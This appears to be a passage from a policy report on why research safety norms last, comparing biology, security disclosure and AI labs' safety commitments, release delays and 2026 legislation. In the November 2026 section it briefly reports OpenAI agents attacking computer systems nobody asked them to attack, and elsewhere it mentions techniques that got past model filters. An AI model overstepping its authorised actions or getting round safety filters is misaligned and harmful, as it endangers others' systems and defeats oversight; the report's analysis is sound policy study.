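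The full restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with filters meant to block requests related to hacking and biology (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). Anthropic said its staff, the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the filters before launch.

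Within days of the release, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's filters. It said it had seen this technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without it. Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

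The government used export controls to take a popular AI model off sale faster than any voluntary policy had. Export controls exist to protect national security and are unrelated to frontier safety frameworks. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate.

### How quickly an open model caught up

Anthropic's restriction was bound to work for only a limited time. In August 2026 Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports Z.ai's claim that it added several layers of protection.

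After a short delay, the weights of GLM-5.3 were public by early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The US government's AI testing centre found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

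Anthropic competes with companies that give their weights away, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of doing so. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises a reply by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model after more than a month. But a month is a short time, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

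In five months, defenders found thousands of flaws but did not have time to repair most of them. The developer could delay general access but could not control how long the delay lasted, as with the largest GPT-2 model, which students matched in about six months. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul promise, and its safeguards show how little such a promise requires when companies choose their own thresholds.

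### The delays of November 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons concern the risk itself, unlike those for the February rewrite.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making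 later models more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to work on safety and security. Smaller experiments continued. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's footnote that these would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

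Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, which made a delay much easier to afford. This fits the prediction that firms with large reserves keep costly rules longer. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is poor evidence of why people bought.

The training delay probably sets Anthropic back much more than it does the field as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but notes that research continues while the training run is delayed.

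The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be delayed 37 days by a 14-day wait and 126 days by the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. During a wait, a company can still do research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

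All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. They also measure only lost speed, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Successful security work could make the delay worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

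Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one generation of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a staff member would expose the delay if it were a pretence. Evaluators inside the company could answer the question if they are allowed to publish what they see.

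Anthropic dropped its promise to delay training, then, oddly, did delay training nine months later. A company can evidently show restraint without a rule that requires it, but no rival could have relied on this restraint when deciding whether to slow down. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

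### What employees can do

Researchers set the earlier norms in this field, and many of them now work for these companies. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with more than 1,100 signatures at first and later 1,386. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

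The letter shows that people at rival companies share a concern, which is one part of a norm, but it contains no rule. The signatories did not promise to refuse any work, and they addressed their request to the government instead of their employers, so they gave up little by signing. The letter still had some influence, as Amodei used its title for his proposal six weeks later.

Researchers have more power when they choose an employer. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would reverse the usual effect of competition for staff by putting careless employers at a disadvantage. The evidence is his own account, however, and Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some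 candidates cite such practices to fit in. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

Staff can also use the threat of quitting to oppose caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success.

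An employer can also punish people who try to enforce a norm. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

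The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not published what information was involved. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but outside evaluators need some of them to do their work. On either account, OpenAI decided which disclosures were not allowed after its employees had made them. Whatever OpenAI intended, other staff who talk to evaluators are likely to be more careful as a result.

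### Laws that build on the companies' promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, turned part of these frameworks into law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports.

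SB 53 does not require a specific level of safety. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that can raise $81 billion. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The law therefore would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but companies now take a greater risk if they publish a rule and quietly ignore it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

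The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The developer still proposes which risks are acceptable, but it has to justify its proposal to a regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company that is considering looser safeguards because a rival is less careful must therefore also consider the risk of a fine.

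The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

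Amodei's November essay proposes a law with many of the same elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Karpf had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that a company winning the race should not decide the race's speed.

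The details of Amodei's plan suggest a wish for relief from competition more than for protection from newcomers. His proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so the law would slow Anthropic more than its own policy does. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Mowshowitz report between them that he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and says that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A firm seeking protection would more likely ask for one mild federal rule that replaced all the others. In September Amodei was open about the commercial appeal of acting together, which would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support,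 presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals.

Capture could also happen after a law passes. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a very capable model, and auditors would face strong pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. The danger is greatest if companies can choose their own auditors. Anthropic chose its evaluators, and Amodei's plan would let either government agencies or organisations they license do the mandatory testing.

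## What separates the norms that lasted from those that did not

AI companies' safety promises were expensive to keep, and for most of their history nobody outside the companies could enforce them. Because both conditions applied at once, it is impossible to tell from the promises alone which did more damage. The other six norms had different combinations of such conditions.

| Norm | Outcome | Cost of keeping it | Can others see a breach? | Capable actors | Gatekeeper | Codification | Do established firms gain? |
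|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause and guidelines | Pause ended as planned; guidelines codified, then revised on evidence | Seven months' delay, then containment | Rarely | A small field that grew quickly | NIH, for its grantees | Grant condition from 1976 | A little, by avoiding stricter laws |
| Gain-of-function pauses | Researchers ended theirs after a year; government later codified stricter rules | Credit and grants, few sales | Rarely before publication | A few dozen influenza researchers in 2012 | Federal funders | Funding condition from 2013, ban from 2026 | No |
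| No pregnancies from edited embryos | Codified in many countries; one known breach | Low so far, with few patients | Only if someone reveals it | Thousands can edit DNA, fewer can also run IVF | FDA and patent owners | US budget rider and foreign bans | Yes, gene therapy companies |
| Screening of DNA orders | Large suppliers mostly comply, with poor test results; partly codified | A few dollars per customer, some lost sales | Only through test orders | About 200 sellers of gene-length DNA | None before the 2026 policy | Condition on federally funded buyers | Yes, large suppliers |
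| Private disclosure of software flaws | Held; waiting time revised on evidence; publication narrowed in many bounty schemes | A wait, and sometimes a lucrative secret sale | Early publication yes, secret sale no | Anyone with the skill | None | Partly, in a standard and EU law | Yes, software makers |
| Staged release of AI models | Lapsed | Low in 2019, high once models earned money | Yes | Very few, then many within months | None | None | Only from keeping weights private |
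| AI companies' safety commitments | Narrowed; parts codified | High | Release yes, training hardly | A few leading companies, in at least two countries | None until recently | Partly, in California and the EU | Partly |

The embryo-editing row covers only the rule against pregnancies, because scientists dispute whether they ever agreed to limit laboratory research.

### Testing six predictors

The burden a norm places on those who follow it only partly explains whether it lasts. Private disclosure has lasted, and waiting 90 days is a small burden for most finders. Anthropic's promise to pause training was more demanding, and the company withdrew it before having to act on it. Staged release is the best counterexample, because it began to break down after six months even though it delayed no sales in 2019. Burden also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in November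 2026, when its policy no longer required this.

Visibility seems to protect a norm only when the people who see a breach can act on it. Colleagues cannot respond to breaches they do not know about. The public did not learn that a UCSF laboratory had used an uncertified plasmid until roughly eight months later, and customers still cannot tell which DNA suppliers skip screening. Every departure from staged release was public, but the practice ended anyway because nobody could recall a published model or punish its publisher. In computer security, by contrast, someone who finds a flaw can publish it if the maker misses the deadline.

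Small groups do not always keep a promise longer than large ones, even though fewer people can break it. A group of 39 influenza researchers ended their pause after a year, while private disclosure has lasted among thousands of finders, most of whom have never met. Disclosure is the stronger counterexample because a norm that so many people could break would be expected to fail. It survives partly because a finder who publishes early exposes only one flaw. The number of capable actors matters most where a single breach undoes everyone else's restraint, as when one careless DNA supplier can serve every customer whom the careful ones refuse.

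The presence of a gatekeeper who can enforce the norm best fits the pattern across the seven cases. Funders or regulators can still enforce rules on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and pregnancies using edited embryos, while both AI norms weakened without a gatekeeper to enforce them. The disclosure norm is again the best counterexample, since it has lasted without one.

A gatekeeper's power may also be limited to the work it funds or to its own country. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. If both are right, an American regulator could not provide that much time on its own.

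The effect of codification is harder to test because codification is also one of the outcomes. It can predict only what people do after a text takes effect, and much depends on what the text requires. The best counterexample here is California's AI law, which lets companies rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

Established firms' interests explain which firms ask for a law better than which firms obey a rule. Large DNA suppliers want mandatory screening, but at least ten members of their consortium filled the orders in the disputed MIT test. In AI, firms' interests explain their conduct better. After staged release lapsed, companies that sold access to their models kept withholding the weights, which also protected their income.

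### Changes within a single case

Comparing two fields seldom isolates a cause because they differ in so many ways. A change within one case is better evidence because more of the other conditions stay the same.

Two laboratories handled experiments differently depending on who funded them. After the influenza pause, Ron Fouchier's group could at first restart only the experiments that NIH did not fund, and Herbert Boyer's laboratory skipped NIH's usual safety agreement when Genentech was paying. The scientists and their ambitions were the same whoever paid, so these cases come close to a controlled comparison, and the funder's rule probably made the difference. But both cases concern timing and paperwork, so they don't show whether either laboratory would have taken a serious risk with private money.

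Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of commercial competition changing behaviour, because Google's knowledge of the risks can hardly have changed much in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and the announcement of its own chatbot. But Google had been holding back more out of its own caution than because of any shared rule, so the case is better evidence of how firms react to rivals than of how norms end.

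Private investors began funding embryo editing while the law stayed the same. The informal stigma seems to have weakened, but no company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This supports the idea that commercial pressure weakens colleagues' disapproval sooner than it overcomes a legal barrier. However, editing methods also improved during those years, and that alone may have changed some scientists' minds.

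Money can also pull a single norm in two directions, as bug bounties did when they encouraged private reporting but discouraged publication.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to accept a delay, but in November it accepted one. Between the two decisions the company became much richer and found new reasons to worry about AI. Either change could explain why it accepted the delay, so the decisions are weaker evidence of what makes a norm last than they seem.

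### Explanations that do not need commerce

Some norms ended because the researchers who set them meant them to be temporary. The recombinant DNA pause lasted until the meeting that the scientists had asked for. The influenza researchers also planned a temporary pause, but they ended it before every government had decided on safety conditions. Their plan mostly explains why the pause ended, but not exactly when.

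Better evidence about the hazard explains why NIH relaxed its rules for E. coli K-12. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model, because the company's monitoring was weakest for the most capable attackers. It does not explain the end of the pause in influenza research, since critics were still asking for an independent assessment.

Anthropic partly blamed competition for its rewrite, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member also preferred flexible responses over binding commitments. New evidence of safety does not explain the change.

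New technology explains why disclosure deadlines were shorter in 2026 and largely explains why staged release ended, although companies that sold computing power sped up the copying of GPT-2.

The UCSF researchers who used the plasmid prematurely, He Jiankui, and the influenza researchers had no products on sale. Rivalry for credit is enough to explain the first two cases, and it may have made the influenza researchers impatient.

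Commerce is a better explanation for a shorter list:

- UCSF's silence about its breach once companies were offering money;
- permanent secrecy in some bug bounty programmes;
- DNA suppliers that save money by not screening;
- the hurried chatbot launches of early 2023;
- Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

In each of these cases, someone was already selling something or negotiating a sale. The last case is mixed because AI companies also say they fear foreign governments. In September 2026, Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for making AI's risks worse, but also warned that holding back might leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

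### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Seven famous cases cannot show how voluntary rules usually fare in a market. The American chemical industry offers much larger numbers.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but set no target for how much. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. AI companies' early safety frameworks had much the same design.

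King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business that year.

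Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, but they also polluted more for their size and sector. In the main analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership brought no measurable benefit than that it did harm.

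Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn activists' attention to the firms outside it. If so, a voluntary rule could do some good without changing its members' behaviour, though King and Lenox's data cannot confirm this.

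The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members may simply have reported their pollution more fully. The programme also had targets other than emissions. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership increased pollution but sharply reduced accidents. This would make commercial sense, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

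### Expulsion, audits and inspection

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a follow-up with Jennifer Nash that compared four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 firms. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, though with only four programmes this is suggestive at best.

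Trade associations can seldom do much more than expel a member, because competition law limits how rivals may punish one another. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, supported genuine self-regulation but warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that firms could also use it to damage rivals they feared they could not beat in the market. Leading AI companies or DNA suppliers would invite this suspicion if they jointly boycotted a careless newcomer.

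Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, so researchers could test whether audits alone would help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

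King later became more hopeful about the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that successful schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from governments or campaigners, and that his research had helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. Audits have become routine. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo them, and reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. There is no comparison group, so we cannot tell from that figure whether the programme caused the fall. The studies may have been disappointing partly because an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste without finding out whether the plan works.

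Government inspection has a better record. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

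In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short argues that threats turn honest effort into a game of cat and mouse. Selection could also explain part of the result, because a firm that promises to behave only when threatened was probably less willing from the start. The result does not necessarily contradict King and Lenox. Inspectors have legal powers even when they don't mention them, so a company can cooperate willingly while knowing what might happen if it stopped. The evaluators inside Anthropic are there at the company's invitation, which makes them closer to Responsible Care's auditors.

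### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for long periods. In 1990 she proposed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements shared. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these conditions against 91 later studies.

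The second column below counts real communities from that review. A community counts in favour if it met the condition and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. Cox and colleagues split three of the conditions into two parts each, and the table gives only the part more relevant to research norms.

| Condition | Communities for and against | Closest match among the seven norms | Poorest match |
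|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 53 to 10 | Influenza pause, with named signatories | Private disclosure, since anyone can find a flaw |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 20 to 2 | Private disclosure | DNA screening, where careful suppliers pay and everyone benefits |
| Members can change the rules | 36 to 13 | Influenza pause | Edited pregnancies, where legislators decide |
| Monitors are members or answer to them | 35 to 3 | Private disclosure, where finders watch makers | AI commitments, where companies mostly judged themselves |
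| Penalties that grow with the offence | 25 to 11 | Recombinant DNA rules for NIH grantees | Staged release, which had no penalties |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 to 10 | Private disclosure, through outside coordinators | AI commitments |
| Government respects members' right to make rules | 35 to 16 | Most of the seven in their early years | Gain-of-function research since 2025 |
| Several layers of organisation | 34 to 17 | Gain-of-function rules of 2026 | Staged release |

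Private disclosure comes closest to meeting the conditions on monitors and benefits, the two with the best records. This may help explain how it lasted without a gatekeeper. The influenza pause fully met the condition that members should be able to change the rules, which made it easy for them to end the pause.

Ostrom's work may not apply to dangerous research, because villagers who cut down their forest lose their own firewood, whereas influenza researchers would bear only a tiny share of the harm from an epidemic. King and Lenox make a similar point about chemicals. The companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions.

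Who should do the monitoring also depends on who would suffer from a breach. *Popular information*, a summary of Ostrom's work on the Nobel Prize website, recommends insiders, while King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders". Insiders are a good choice when a breach would hurt them, but a monitor who answers only to the members has much less reason to be strict when the victims would be strangers.

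### What seven cases cannot settle

With six predictors and seven cases, luck alone could produce a convincing pattern. Suppose that each norm either lasted or did not, and that each predictor were a coin toss unrelated to the outcome. The chance that a particular predictor would match at least six of the seven outcomes, directly or in reverse, is one in eight. The chance that at least one of the six predictors would do so is

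1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 55%.

Norms with gatekeepers lasted and those without them did not, with one clear exception, so this pattern alone deserves little confidence. Comparisons within single laboratories and evidence on government inspection give it more support. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) note in *Design principles in commons science* that researchers on shared resources also rely heavily on case studies, because large datasets covering many systems are difficult to produce.

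The predictors also tend to occur together. Governments pay for much of biology and can enforce rules through grants, while private investors pay for most leading AI work and no funder has comparable power to enforce rules. Comparing the two fields therefore can't show whether a norm lasted because a gatekeeper enforced it or because commercial pressure was weaker. The American rider on embryo editing is valuable evidence because it binds companies as well as universities, but it has faced little commercial demand so far.

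Unseen breaches also distort the comparison. Anyone can see when a published model breaks a norm, but breaches inside laboratories can go unnoticed for years. Goodman's notes about UCSF's dealings with companies became part of a court's findings 18 years after he wrote them. If similar secrets remain in other fields, some norms have done worse than the table suggests, and visibility may help norms last more than it appears to.

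Several outcomes could change soon. Congress could omit the embryo rider from its next spending law, and the new DNA screening policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

### An invented norm

Suppose twelve laboratories are developing engineered gut bacteria as medicines. They agree not to give volunteers any strain that can spread between people until it has passed two years of animal tests. Each laboratory has an independent 2% chance of breaking the rule in any year. One breach is enough to end the norm, because nobody can withdraw a strain once it has spread.

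If 12 laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of breaching a norm in a given year, the chance of a year without a breach would be 0.98¹², or about 78%. If a single breach ended the norm, it would last about 4.6 years on average. If new companies raised the number of laboratories to 30, the average would fall to 2.2 years.

If the original twelve laboratories depend on a public funder that withdraws grants from anyone who breaks the rule, and this cuts each laboratory's yearly chance of breaking it to 0.5%, the rule's expected life rises to about 17 years. If three of the twelve have only private money and stay at 2%, the expected life falls to 10 years. If those three also find customers, and their chance rises to 5%, it falls to 5.5 years. The funder can still penalize nine of the twelve laboratories, but most of the risk now comes from the other three.

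These percentages are invented, and they assume that laboratories act independently. But a laboratory that hears of a rival's coming launch is more likely to hurry, so the norm could fail much sooner. A public register of trials would help if a regulator could stop a trial before it began, but would do little as a record of past trials. Liability for infections would also help if investigators could trace a strain to its maker.

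Whether the norm should last also depends on how dangerous the bacteria are. If good experiments showed that they died within hours outside the gut, the laboratories could shorten the tests without weakening their commitment to safety. If the danger remained, the laboratories would do better to put the two-year rule into the licence for a patented technique that all twelve needed than to sign another statement. The licence would also bind the three privately funded laboratories, at least until the patent expired or somebody found another technique.
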